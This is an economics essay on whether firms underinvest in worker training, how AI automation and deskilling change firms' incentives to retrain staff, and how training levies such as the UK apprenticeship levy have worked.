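Suppose a firm can borrow at 8 percent and could run four courses, which would return 20, 12, 8 and 4 percent. It runs the first three and skips the fourth. Those three return 13 percent on average, well above the cost of borrowing, yet the firm would lose money on the fourth. An average return on training that firms have already done shows that the training paid off, but not what the next course would earn.

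The fourth course might still be worth running. If it also gave the worker a gain equal to 10 percent of its cost, the total return would be 14 percent, and skipping it would be underinvestment. So the firm's own return on the training it provides, whether high or low, isn't enough to tell whether it trains too little.

A firm that passed up the 20 percent course would be making a mistake even from its own point of view, so neither poaching nor the worker's raise could explain the choice. The firm might be short of cash, or its managers might not know what the course was worth. When a firm passes up a high return, that is therefore evidence of too little training, but not of the problem Pigou worried about.

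Firms might even train too much, at least from their competitors' point of view. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, training lowers a firm's costs, so the firm cuts its prices and takes profit from its rivals. When competition for customers is fierce and workers rarely move between firms, firms in the model train more than would maximize the industry's total profit. But customers gain from the lower prices, so that amount of training may not be too much overall.

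### Do firms train more when workers are likely to stay?

Spain provided a good test in 2022, when it sharply restricted temporary contracts. Economists at Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, worked with academics to study 3.1 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. Before the reform, 3 percent of advertisements for the occupations that relied most on temporary contracts mentioned training, compared with 8 percent for those that relied on them least. By 2024 the gap had closed.

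The economists found no comparable rise in France, Germany, the Netherlands or the UK. Other perks, such as pension plans and flexible hours, did not grow similarly, which makes it less likely that employers were just writing more generous advertisements. Spain's labour force survey also recorded more people taking part in formal training. Some of the increase came from firms that changed their behaviour, and some from a shift in hiring towards firms that already trained more.

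Whether this means Spanish firms had been training too little depends on the type of skill. A skill specific to one firm is worth little to anyone if the job ends in six months, so it makes sense not to teach it to a temporary worker. A general skill would be just as useful in the worker's next job, so a firm that withholds it only because she is leaving may be causing a loss. The advertisements don't show which kind of training employers added.

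Employers have also tried to keep workers by agreeing not to hire one another's staff. Such no-poach agreements were once common in American franchise chains, where owners defended them as a way to protect their spending on training. Martins and Thomas (2022), in *Training, Worker Mobility, and Employer Coordination*, looked for signs of similar coordination in Portugal. In records from 2009 to 2011, workers were considerably less likely to move between two firms in the same employers' association than between similar firms that did not share one. Firms in associations also provided much more training.

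Martins and Thomas did not observe any agreements, and firms that join associations may differ from others in ways that make them train more. Their explanation also depends on a limit to how far a trainee's pay can fall. In their model, restricting outside offers increases training when there is a minimum wage, but makes no difference if workers can accept any wage while learning.

They also cite Starr's American study of non-compete clauses, which bar workers from joining a competitor after they leave. Starr estimated that moving from no enforcement of these clauses to the average state's level raised firm-sponsored training by 14 percent and lowered hourly wages. The increase in training is small next to the nearly fivefold increase needed in Ma and colleagues' model. Restricting workers' movement is also an unattractive remedy because workers get more training but lose some bargaining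 power, and therefore some pay.

### The case that competition helps

Silliman and Willén (2025), in *Beyond Training*, argue that economists have focused too much on firms and too little on workers. They surveyed about 20,000 people in Norway and linked the answers to official records. The main analysis covers 9,955 private-sector workers. Workers were more likely to report having become better at their job over the past year in places and occupations where employers competed harder for them. The difference between less and more competitive markets was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

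Most of this learning came informally, from doing the work, studying alone and watching colleagues. These activities were much more closely associated with feeling better at the job than formal training was. This fits Becker's theory, in which a worker who can take her skills elsewhere has more reason to acquire them. Formal training was also more common in competitive markets on average, although in some sectors it was less common there. Silliman and Willén think that firms under competitive pressure have to keep their workers' skills from falling behind.

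The first measure of competition is flawed because it combines workers' answers about how easily they could find another job with their answers about whether outside opportunities give them a reason to learn. People who are keen to learn may therefore report both more competition and more progress. The result held when the researchers instead measured how concentrated employment was among a few firms, so this flaw cannot explain all of it. But the main outcome is still workers' own opinion of their progress, and part of the pattern reflects the kinds of occupations found in competitive markets.

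Silliman and Willén also ran experiments in which 1,026 workers and 1,001 managers read about an imaginary job market. Those who read about a competitive market expected more learning and valued training more highly. That market was described as having strong pressure to innovate as well as plentiful jobs elsewhere, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of competition for workers. They also measured what people expected to do rather than what they did.

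Even if the findings are correct, they do not rule out underinvestment. Competition could raise both the amount of training and the amount worth doing, leaving the gap between them as wide as before. The findings do give reason to expect trouble for workers who lose their jobs, because they can no longer learn on the job.

### Other reasons for low training

Firms may train some workers less because the training would achieve less. In the eight-country survey that Indeed Hiring Lab commissioned, workers without a degree were less likely than those with one to get training from their employer, by 17 percentage points in the United States and 21 in France. If training adds little to these workers' output, firms are right to spend the money elsewhere. But if these workers get less training because their jobs are often insecure, firms are skipping some worthwhile training. The gap in training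 rates would look the same in either case. The survey also found that 67 percent of American employees considered learning new skills a personal priority, while 48 percent thought their employer did. This shows that employees want more training, perhaps because someone else would pay for it, but not that the training would be worth its cost.

A lack of cash or management capacity could explain the part of the size gap that productivity and wages don't. A firm with twelve employees may have nobody to cover for a colleague on a course and nobody whose job is to find good courses. These problems can cause real underinvestment, but they call for different remedies. A loan could help a firm that is short of cash. Advice could help a manager who doesn't know which courses work, whereas a subsidy might persuade that manager to buy a bad one.

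Uncertainty, by contrast, can make waiting the right choice for everyone. Suppose a $10,000 course is worth $20,000 in total if a firm keeps its current software and $5,000 if it switches, and the two are equally likely. Training now has an expected net gain of $2,500. If the firm will know the answer in a month, it can wait and train only if it keeps the software, for an expected gain of about $5,000. An outsider looking at the firm during that month would see a worthwhile course going undone, though the firm would be right to delay it.

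### Kept workers and dismissed workers

There is a good case that firms train the workers they keep too little, but nobody knows by how much. The Spanish reform and Starr's study both suggest that firms hold back on training when they expect workers to leave, and Ma and colleagues give good reasons to think that firms, not workers, usually make the decisions about training. The shortage is probably worst in small firms and insecure jobs. It is probably smaller than the model's 79 percent, since people learn so much informally, and outright poaching seems to account for little of it.

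The evidence that firms will not pay for training is stronger for dismissed workers. If employers hesitate to train people on temporary contracts, who may stay for months, they have even less reason to train someone who is about to leave. But none of these studies followed dismissed workers, so none measured whether training them would have been worth the cost.

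## How does AI change a firm's reasons to retrain?

Most of that evidence comes from firms that had to either train or hire someone to do the work. AI adds the option of doing neither, which changes what training is worth to a firm. Most of the effects push firms to train less, but one pushes them to train more. Economists have measured few of these effects, so much of the argument rests on models, and some of it on guesses about how fast AI will improve.

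### Skills that go out of date sooner

The $10,000 course in the earlier example was worth taking because the skill lasted four years. If new software made the skill useless after two years, the course would add only $10,000 to output, which is what it costs.

| How long the skill lasts | Gain to the worker | Expected gain to the firm | Expected gain to later employers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
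| 4 years | $12,000 | about $6,370 | about $1,630 | $20,000 |
| 3 years | $9,000 | $5,145 | $855 | $15,000 |
| 2 years | $6,000 | $3,700 | $300 | $10,000 |

The firm can skip the two-year course without any net loss of value, since any allowance for risk or delayed gains makes the course a loss. A government grant of $6,300 would still persuade the firm to run it by cutting the firm's own cost to $3,700, but the grant would create no net value. So if firms train less as AI improves, some of the training they drop will no longer be worth doing, and losing it is not a market failure.

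Some of the retraining that firms refuse would still be worth doing. A skill that lasts three years is worth $5,000 more than the course costs, but the firm expects to get back barely half of what it spends. Cheaper teaching can also bring the problem back. If AI tutors cut the price of the course for a two-year skill to $6,000, the course would be worth $4,000 more than it cost, but the firm would still refuse because it would expect to get back only $3,700.

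A short-lived skill also leaves rivals less time to poach the worker. Later employers get 8 percent of the gain from the four-year skill and 3 percent from the two-year one, while the training firm gets 32 percent from the four-year skill and 37 percent from the two-year one. Other things being equal, a firm keeps a larger share of the return on teaching this year's software than on teaching judgement that a worker will take from job to job.

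When a skill pays off for only a short time, a dismissed worker loses part of that payoff while she looks for work. If she needed a year to find a job that used the two-year skill, she would gain $3,000 and her new employer $2,000. The course would be worth taking only if it cost less than $5,000.

Claims about how quickly AI is shortening the useful life of skills are mostly conjecture. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes a "supervision threshold", the level of skill at which people know enough to direct AI and catch its mistakes. People below it compete with AI. Garicano expects the threshold to keep rising, so a worker who is trained to just above it today may soon fall below it. But skills well above it could become more valuable, because one person could apply them to far more work.

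### When AI costs less than the worker

If a claims handler produces $60,000 of work a year and earns $52,000, her firm keeps $8,000. If software could do the same work for $20,000, the firm would keep $40,000. No ordinary course will make her $32,000 a year more productive in the same job. The firm could retrain her for work the software can't do, but only if it has such work and retraining her costs less than hiring someone who already has the skills.

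Economists usually count cheaper production as an overall gain, even when it hurts workers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that firms can automate so much that their own profits suffer. Displaced workers are also customers, and when they spend less, every firm in the industry sells less. A firm that automates keeps all the savings on wages but bears only part of the lost sales.

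In their model, *N* identical firms sell the same product. For each task, *w* is the wage and *c* the cost of using AI, so the saving is *s* = *w* − *c*. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover a share η of their old pay through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore costs the industry this much in sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

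The firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/*N*, and its rivals lose the rest. Some tasks are harder to hand to AI than others, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. The results are:

share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k

share that would give all the firms the highest profit = (s − ℓ) / k

excess automation = ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

Suppose there are seven firms, a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use these values in their charts. Each automated task saves a firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales, $5 of which the firm itself loses. With *k* at $100, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, though 35 percent would be best for all of them. Compared with no automation, their profit rises by less than $2 per $100 of the original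 wage bill, whereas it would rise by about $6 if they automated 35 percent. Workers' income falls to about 55 percent of its old level, instead of 76 percent.

Every firm can foresee this, but none has a reason to stop automating, because a firm that held back would give up the savings and still lose sales as its rivals automated.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on excess automation | Why |
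|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Shrinks it | Displaced workers recover more income, so sales fall less |
| Giving workers a share of profits | Shrinks it | Workers spend part of the profits in the industry |
| An agreement among firms | Unlikely to last | Each firm earns more by breaking it |
| Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone | None | The payment doesn't change what a firm gains from automating one more task |
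| A tax on profits | None | It takes the same share of profit however much the firm automates |
| An automation tax, charged on each task | Removes it | The firm pays for the sales its rivals lose |

If retraining doubled the share of pay that displaced workers recover, to 60 percent, excess automation in the example would fall from 30 percentage points to 17. Firms would automate slightly more, about 67 percent of tasks, but each layoff would do less harm, so the best level for the firms as a group would rise to 50 percent. Wage insurance and severance pay work the same way in the model, so retraining has no advantage there over other ways of restoring workers' income.

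A Pigouvian tax of $30 per automated task, equal to the amount rivals lose, would remove the excess automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. But firms get the full benefit of the tax only if the government returns the revenue to them. In the example, each firm would pay about $10.50 per $100 of its original wage bill to protect a gain of about $6. If the money went to retraining instead, firms would be worse off than with no tax unless the retraining restored much of the lost income.

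### How much of the layoff trap survives other assumptions?

The result depends heavily on how much workers spend in the industry that dismissed them. Few claims handlers spend half their pay on insurance. If they spent 5 percent, the excess would be 3 percentage points instead of 30, and the right tax would be $3 a task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one industry understates the problem, because layoffs in each industry reduce spending in all the others.

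That is a fair reply, but the whole economy can adjust in a way that one industry can't. When income moves from workers to owners, who save more of it, the extra saving lowers interest rates. Cheaper borrowing then encourages investment and spending elsewhere, which can replace what the workers no longer buy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the lost sales would not justify a tax if interest rates could adjust freely. They argue that the adjustment fails when rates are already near zero, or when displaced workers cannot borrow to keep up their spending. Their model has no interest rate, so it can't show how often the adjustment fails. They also note that business investment overtook consumer spending as the largest contributor to US growth in early 2026, and they interpret this as a sign of strain on demand. It could equally mean that investment was replacing the lost spending.

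The example also assumes that displaced workers recover only 30 percent of their pay. Studies of past layoffs find lasting losses of 15 to 25 percent of earnings, which suggests that workers eventually recover about 80 percent. At that rate, the excess falls to about 9 points, and with the 5 percent spending share as well, it falls to less than one point. If displaced workers went on to earn more than before, firms would automate too little. AI could make recovery harder than it was in the past by reducing demand for the same occupation at many employers at once, but nobody yet knows whether it will.

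The number of firms matters less, as long as there is more than one. A single firm would bear all the lost sales itself, so it would have no reason to automate too much. In the original example, excess automation is 17.5 points with two firms and cannot exceed 35 points with any number of firms. In a real market, a firm with most of the sales would also bear most of the loss, so it would hold back more than its small rivals.

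So far the trap exists only in the model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be a sign of it, since a technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, but they accept that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show. In their model, retraining is also free and no firm decides whether to provide it. A model by Beraja and Zorzi, which they contrast with their own, is closer to the retraining problem. In that model, firms can automate too much even if sales never fall, because they ignore the hardship of displaced workers who cannot borrow while they look for new jobs.

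### The junior work that paid for training

Garicano points out in Silicon Continent that a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. The associate brings in more than she is paid and learns the trade in return. This is another form of the pay cut Becker described, and it is available even to people with no savings. But if AI reviews the contracts, she has little left to offer in exchange for her training.

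*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this idea. The novice has no money and cannot make a binding promise to pay later, so she works for the senior in exchange for gradual training. Rayo explains in an interview (Kim, 2026, *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*) that AI affects this bargain in two ways. It does the simplest work at almost no cost, so a novice must know more before her work is useful. But it can also make a fully trained person more productive, which leaves more to teach and makes the training more valuable.

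Which effect is larger depends on how much a trained person produces compared with a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much, training is at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI.

A simplified calculation shows where this number comes from. Suppose the novice works unpaid for *T* years, a graduate produces *X* a year, and the yearly interest rate is *r*. The novice will leave if she can already do better elsewhere, so the senior must hold back enough knowledge to give her a reason to stay until the end. This limits what she can produce with *t* years of training left to *X*·e^(−rt). Valued at the start of training, all the work she does for the senior is worth:

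T × X × e^(−rT)

The senior gains most when *T* = 1/*r*. The novice then starts with enough knowledge to produce *X*/*e*, a little over a third of a graduate's output. If AI alone produces less than that, her work is useful from the first day and the bargain doesn't change. If AI produces more, the senior has to teach her up to AI's level before her work is worth anything, and then has less knowledge left to exchange for it.

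Suppose a fully trained worker produces $300,000 a year. If AI produces $100,000 by itself, neither the length of training nor the senior's gain from it changes. If AI produces $150,000, training becomes about 30 percent shorter and the senior gains about 6 percent less. If it produces $250,000, training becomes more than 80 percent shorter and the senior gains about 59 percent less. The firm stops training novices if that gain no longer covers the cost of taking one on. But if AI produced $150,000 by itself and also raised a trained worker's output to $450,000, the senior would gain 50 percent more than without AI.

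The same problem can affect a 45-year-old claims handler who changes occupation. She also starts near the bottom, where AI may now do the tasks that once let newcomers earn a wage while they learned. Her earlier experience helps only if it makes her more capable than AI in the new job.

Garicano and Rayo study one senior and one novice, while Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, looks at who learns from whom across a whole economy. Novices pick up unwritten know-how by working beside experts, and accept lower pay to work with better ones. But pay cannot fall below zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places. When AI takes over some of the junior work, these experts need fewer novices for each project. The novices they no longer need go to less skilled experts, learn less, and later teach less to their own novices. Output rises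 at once, but growth can then slow for a long time, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose a leading lawyer needs six juniors on each case and can supervise two cases. If AI cuts the need to four juniors a case, she trains eight people instead of twelve. But if it also saves her enough time to take on four cases, she trains sixteen. Ide thinks the early evidence better fits the outcome where she trains fewer people, though there are no data yet on where the displaced juniors went.

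Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, add that a firm has little reason to consider the learning its juniors lose when it automates, because the skills would be just as useful to other employers. In their model, the same technology also helps managers create new tasks for juniors to learn from. Cheaper AI can therefore lead to more learning or much less, depending on which effect is larger. They warn that a general tax on the technology could backfire by discouraging the new tasks too. They prefer to tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidize spending on new ones. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax falls only on tasks taken from workers, so it might avoid this problem if officials could distinguish automating existing tasks from creating new ones.

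Workers can also weaken their own skills. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models people who choose how much of their work to hand to AI. AI improves their results today, but they learn only a quarter as much from the work it does for them. Beginners gain the most from AI at first, so they use it most, and many never become skilled enough to work without it. When Cai fitted the model to data on wages and job turnover, workers split into a skilled group and a group that depends on AI. If everyone starts their career at the bottom, they hand over an average of 88 percent of their work, while the best share for society is 39 percent. Shortening a career from 30 years to 10 makes the split worse because people have less time to benefit from the skills they build, which is relevant to older workers who retrain.

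Cai argues for government action because workers who copy AI harm other people. AI in this model learns from what workers do, so copying leaves it with less to learn from. Cai suggests taxing AI use or requiring junior workers to do a minimum amount of work by hand, as trainee doctors do. The best policy raises welfare by about 6 to 12 percent in the long run, but by 1.5 percent or less after counting the output lost while people rebuild their skills. Cai also accepts that AI can improve without fresh human data in areas such as formal mathematics. If that became true of most office work, workers would still lose skills, but in this model the government would have no reason to step in, because the workers themselves would bear the loss.

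Some evidence supports parts of this account. Cai cites a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted AI employed 7.7 percent fewer junior staff, with no change in senior staff. Afrouzi and colleagues describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people randomly assigned to use AI learned fewer of the skills they needed for later work. Neither study measures how much expertise an economy loses over a generation, and estimates of that loss come only from models.

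### Teaching staff to use AI

Firms have a stronger reason to teach AI skills because the training is often short and pays off quickly. Suppose a $1,000 course adds $2,500 a year to a worker's output for two years. If the firm again keeps 40 percent of the gain and 15 percent of workers leave each year, it can expect $1,850 back, so it will pay for the course without a grant. Other employers may also find it hard to tell who uses AI well, which, in Acemoglu and Pischke's theory, lets a firm keep more of the gain.

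Data on how much firms spend are patchy. In *Companies are pouring billions into AI and cutting training budgets*, Safstrom (2026) reports a forecast that spending on AI would rise 44 percent in 2026 and training budgets only 5 percent. Average learning time had fallen from 47 to 40 hours per employee. Nearly three-quarters of knowledge workers used AI at work, but 60 percent said they had received no formal training in how to use it well. Safstrom, who runs the charitable arm of an American association of human-resources managers, wrote the piece to argue for more spending on staff.

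These numbers don't prove that firms train too little. Spending on AI pays for computing as well as software, and training budgets needn't grow at the same rate. Learning time could fall because courses have become shorter and better, or because staff are teaching one another, as they were at the New York businesses.

Large employers' promises are also hard to judge. Amazon has committed more than $1.2 billion to train hundreds of thousands of workers for jobs that use more technology, according to Safstrom. Even if that means only 200,000 people, it is about $6,000 each, enough for a substantial course but not the $10,000 one. IBM plans to hire more entry-level staff and redesign their jobs, which suggests it still expects juniors to be worth training.

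There is less evidence on who gets AI training, though the Indeed survey's gap between workers with and without degrees suggests that access may be unequal. Firms may also train some workers so that they can dismiss others. If a course lets six claims handlers do the work of ten, the firm has a reason to train six and dismiss the other four. Its training budget would rise, but none of it would be spent on the workers it dismissed.

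## Do training levies make firms train more?

A $3,700 grant would persuade the firm in the earlier example to run its $10,000 course. Many governments fund such grants through a training levy, a payroll charge that employers can get back by training people. Whether the levy makes firms train more depends largely on how they get the money back.

### Three kinds of levy

In a levy-grant scheme, every employer above a certain size pays into a common fund. A firm that trains someone sends the fund proof of the course and its cost, and the fund pays part of the bill. Singapore has long run its Skills Development Levy this way, charging employers 0.25 percent of wages, up to about S$11 a month per worker.

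Suppose a firm with a $5 million payroll pays a 1 percent levy. It owes $50,000 a year whether or not it trains anyone, so the levy alone gives it no reason to train, but the grant does. If the fund pays 40 percent of the cost of approved courses, the $10,000 course costs the firm $6,000, a little less than the $6,370 it expects to gain. After 13 such courses in a year, the firm has received more in grants than it paid in levy.

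A train-or-pay rule sets a minimum instead. Quebec, for example, requires larger employers to spend 1 percent of payroll on training or pay the difference. If our firm's minimum is $50,000 and it had planned to spend only $20,000, the next $30,000 of training is free, because the firm would have to pay that money anyway. It will run the $10,000 course even if it expects to gain only $100 from it. A firm that already spends $60,000 has no added incentive to train and will still refuse the course.

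Under a reclaimable levy, each firm pays into an account in its own name and can spend the money only on approved training before a deadline. Britain has used this design since 2017. As with train-or-pay, a firm with money to use up has little reason to care how good a course is. It can also gain by replacing training it used to buy with an approved version.

| Design | What the $10,000 course costs the firm, if the scheme covers every kind of cost | Firms it leaves unmoved |
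|---|---|---|
| Levy with 40 percent grants | $6,000 | Those that expect to gain less than $6,000 |
| Train-or-pay rule | Nothing up to the minimum, then $10,000 | Those that already spend more than the minimum |
| Reclaimable levy | Nothing while the account lasts, then $10,000 | Those that have emptied their account |

### Paying for training that firms would have done anyway

Deadweight is easiest to see in the scheme with grants. Suppose firms are considering 100 courses at $10,000 each. They expect to gain more than $10,000 from each of 30 courses and will pay for these without help. They expect to gain between $6,000 and $10,000 from each of another 20, so they will go ahead with these only if they get a 40 percent grant. They expect to gain less than $6,000 from each of the other 50 and will not go ahead even with the grant.

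The fund pays $4,000 toward each of 50 courses, or $200,000 in total. Firms would have run 30 of those courses anyway, so $120,000 of the money, or 60 percent, is deadweight. The fund has spent $10,000 for each of the 20 extra courses, which is the full price of a course.

Most of the grant money has only moved from some employers to others. Society bears only the cost of running the scheme, plus any harm the levy does to hiring and pay. If that comes to 20 cents for each dollar of grant, the scheme costs society $40,000. If each extra course creates $10,000 more than it costs, as in the example, the 20 extra courses create $200,000, and four would be enough to break even. If each creates only $1,000 more than it costs, the 20 courses create $20,000, which is less than the scheme costs. Whether a levy is worthwhile therefore depends as much on the value of the extra training as on the rate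 of deadweight, but evaluations rarely measure that value.

Officials can try to avoid subsidizing training that firms would have done anyway by paying only for training above last year's level. Firms can respond by postponing courses one year and running twice as many the next.

### Britain's industrial training boards

Britain tried the common fund first. The Industrial Training Act of 1964 responded to a complaint, similar to Pigou's, that firms that trained workers were losing them to firms that did not. It let ministers set up a board of employers, trade unionists and educators for each industry. By the end of the 1960s, more than two dozen boards were charging levies and paying grants. The engineering board began with a levy of 2.5 percent of payroll.

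Small firms complained the most. They paid the levy but often had nobody to fill in the forms or run courses that met the board's standard, so they thought they were paying for large companies' training departments. Critics also suspected that many grants rewarded training that firms already did.

Parliament answered these complaints in 1973 by capping most levies at 1 percent and letting boards exempt firms that trained well enough for their own needs. This removed much of the paperwork, but it also defeated much of the boards' purpose. The argument for the boards was that firms trained only for their own needs, and an exempt firm had no reason to do more.

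Margaret Thatcher's government closed most of the boards in the early 1980s because it preferred voluntary training arrangements within each industry and wanted to cut public spending, which by then included the boards' running costs. Construction kept its board, which still charges a levy. This is probably because building workers often change employers, and poaching theory predicts the largest losses in trades like that.

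It is hard to tell how much training the boards added. Each one covered a whole industry at once, so there was no similar group of firms outside the scheme to compare with. Apprentice numbers in manufacturing fell during the 1970s, but so did manufacturing jobs.

### The apprenticeship levy of 2017

Since April 2017, UK employers have paid a levy of 0.5 percent on their annual pay bill above £3 million. A firm with a pay bill of £5 million owes £10,000. In England the money went into an online account, the government added 10 percent, and the firm had 24 months to spend it on apprenticeships. Smaller employers paid no levy, and the government covered 90 percent of their apprentices' training costs, rising to 95 percent in 2019. Ministers also tightened the rules on what counted as an apprenticeship, for example by requiring apprentices to spend a fifth of their time training away from their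 normal work.

The number of people starting apprenticeships fell from around 500,000 a year before the levy to about 390,000 in 2018/19. Intermediate apprenticeships, at roughly the level of school exams taken at 16, fell from as much as 60 percent of starts (about 300,000 a year) to 37 percent (about 144,000). Higher apprenticeships, which go beyond the exams taken at 18, rose from 4 percent (about 20,000) to 19 percent (about 74,000).

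*The impact of the Apprenticeship Levy on Apprenticeships and other training outcomes* (Patrignani, Conlon and colleagues, 2021), published by a research centre at the London School of Economics, compared firms that paid the levy with firms that did not, to separate its effect from other changes over the period. The study linked official records of learners, employers and levy accounts, and measured each firm's new apprentices as a share of its employees in 2015/16 and 2018/19. It grouped firms by how much they had trained before the levy and by either size or industry. Within each group, it subtracted the change in this share among non-payers from the change among payers. If the share fell by one percentage point among payers and three among non-payers, the levy's estimated effect would be an increase of two points, even though the share fell for both.

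Much of the levy's apparent benefit was a smaller fall in apprenticeships among the firms that paid it. Among small firms with a middling record of training, intermediate apprenticeships fell 2.5 points less for payers than for non-payers. (A small firm can owe the levy if it belongs to a larger group.) Higher apprenticeships grew more among payers, with a gap of 0.5 points at the large firms that had trained the most before. Among firms with 50 to 249 employees, the share with at least one new apprentice rose from 48 to 55 percent for payers and fell from 36 to 25 percent for non-payers.

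The most believable estimate comes from a narrower comparison, between about 3,360 levy payers with pay bills below £8 million and about 55,200 similar firms that paid nothing. Both groups trained at nearly the same rate before the levy. Afterwards, the payers' apprenticeship rate rose by more than the other firms' did, by 0.2 percentage points at the intermediate level, 0.2 at the advanced level above it, and 0.1 at the higher level. For a firm with 200 employees, that adds up to about one extra apprentice a year.

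The wider sample gives much larger effects, between 1.9 and 4.1 points, for small firms that had trained nobody before the levy. Part of that gain may come from the definition of a levy payer. It included firms that had an apprentice whose training was paid for with levy money, so some firms may have counted as payers only because they had trained someone. In a firm of 25 people, one apprentice is 4 percent of the workforce.

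Non-payers are also an imperfect guide to what payers would have done without the levy. They had to pay part of the training cost themselves, and there is evidence that government money for their apprentices ran short. If the 2017 reforms held back training by small employers, levy payers would compare well with them even if the levy had no effect. Patrignani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still think their results strongly suggest that the levy increased the number of apprenticeships.

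### New training or new labels?

More apprenticeships need not mean more training. Patrignani and colleagues found no sign that levy payers cut back on other courses, but their data cover only publicly funded training. If a firm stopped buying a management course with its own money and put the same people on a management apprenticeship, the data would show the new apprenticeship but not the lost course.

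Interviews suggest that some firms did this. Dickinson and Hogarth (2021), in *The Benefits of Hindsight*, a University of Warwick report, studied 23 employers, some of which paid the levy. Many of the payers moved into higher apprenticeships, mainly to replace or complement graduate schemes and other advanced training they already ran. They often did so to use up their levy, and sometimes they converted an existing programme. Across England, apprentices had already been getting older, and a growing share were existing employees of the firm. Both trends sped up after 2017.

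Converting a course into an apprenticeship may improve it, because an apprenticeship requires time away from normal work and an independent final assessment. But the gain is small for the money. The share of new apprenticeships that replaced other training remains unknown, because 23 employers are too few to estimate it.

Firms also did not spend all their levy money right away. In 2018/19 levy payers put almost £2.4 billion into their accounts and spent £716 million of levy money on training. They had two years to use each payment, so the gap overstates how much went unused. Still, if a firm turns down training that the levy would cover, the price of the course is probably not its main obstacle. The levy pays for teaching and assessment but not for apprentices' wages or for cover while they study. Dickinson and Hogarth describe employers in low-cost occupations who limited their apprentice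 numbers because of the expense of cover, and one who gave up on apprenticeships altogether.

The number of small firms exempt from the levy that took on apprentices fell substantially after 2017. Dickinson and Hogarth could not attribute the fall to a single cause, but they suspect that several small burdens added up, including the firm's share of the fee and the extra time away from work. They also worry that large firms' expensive higher apprenticeships will use up money that could have trained younger people or supported smaller employers. Small firms made the same complaint about the training boards, though this time they do not pay the levy.

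### The levy in 2026

The UK government is turning the apprenticeship levy into a Growth and Skills Levy. The rate remains 0.5 percent and the threshold £3 million, but an official factsheet, *Growth and Skills Levy* (2026), lists several changes to how levy payers in England can use their money.

| Rule | Before August 2026 | From August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government top-up to the account | 10 percent | None |
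| Time allowed to spend new money | 24 months | 12 months |
| Firm's share of training costs for a new apprentice aged 25 or over, once the account is empty | 5 percent | 25 percent |

The government now pays the full training cost of new apprentices under 25. It has also stopped funding new starts on 16 apprenticeships, including those for team leaders, operations managers and chartered managers, because employers used some apprenticeships mostly to develop established staff. Ending that funding deals with the most obvious relabelling of existing training. But the shorter deadline for spending levy money could encourage more relabelling, since a firm with only a year has less time to plan new training and more reason to convert what it already has.

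The 25 percent share can be enough to stop a firm from training. Suppose the firm expects to gain $6,370 from the $10,000 course, which consists of $4,000 in fees and $6,000 in lost working time that the levy does not cover. If public funds pay all the fees, the firm's cost is $6,000 and it goes ahead. If the firm pays 5 percent of the fees, its cost is $6,200 and it still goes ahead. If it pays 25 percent, its cost is $7,000 and it refuses.

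Since April 2026, employers have also been able to spend levy money on apprenticeship units, short courses of 30 to 140 hours. The government's guidance page *Apprenticeship units* lists ten, including welding and solar panel installation. Three cover AI strategy, buying and governing AI systems, and reorganizing work around them. Each of these three takes 30 hours and receives £750 of funding. Firms that don't pay the levy get the courses free.

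Even so, a claims handler whose work is moving to AI is unlikely to take one of these courses. The unit on adopting and governing AI is for people in leadership roles, according to *AI leadership*, the course page from Skills England, the government's skills agency. Her manager could learn how to introduce the software, but the list has no AI course for the people who will work alongside it.

Ministers may soon make it more expensive for firms to retrain older staff through apprenticeships. *Employers face paying more for training older apprentices* (Camden, 2026) reported that the government was planning to let levy money cover only 75 percent of training costs for apprentices aged 25 and over, even when the firm has money left in its levy account. The change would reportedly be phased in from September 2027. A month after that report, Alan Milburn, a former cabinet minister who led a government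 review of youth unemployment, also recommended that employers pay more for older apprentices (Camden, 2026, *Milburn sets out apprenticeship shake-up to favour young people*). The government has not yet said whether it will accept all of his proposals.

The case for this shift is reasonable. In American payroll data, young people in occupations exposed to AI have lost ground while experienced workers have not, and English apprenticeship starts among 16- to 24-year-olds have fallen by about 40 percent in a decade. But charging firms more for older apprentices will create places for younger ones only if firms see the two as substitutes. One of Camden's sources close to the government called the idea "nonsensical", arguing that employers recruit for the work they need done, not by age. If so, a firm that gives up retraining a 45-year-old may train nobody.

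### What other schemes achieved

Colombia offers a cleaner test because its rule changes abruptly with firm size. Since 2003, firms with at least 15 workers have had to take on at least one apprentice, and more at higher thresholds, or pay a fee. Firms with 14 workers are much like firms with 15, so the rule probably causes any sudden difference between them.

Caicedo, Espinosa and Seibold (2022), in *Unwilling to Train?*, found that firms' response to an apprenticeship quota depended on the skills their industry needed. Firms in high-skill industries tended to avoid apprentices, and some kept their headcount just below a quota threshold. Firms in low-skill industries sought apprentices out, helped by a law that let them pay apprentices less than the ordinary minimum wage. In the economists' model of the whole economy, the extra training still brings large benefits, especially once the supply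 of trained workers grows. They recommend rules that differ by industry, because a single quota puts the heaviest burden on firms where training costs the most.

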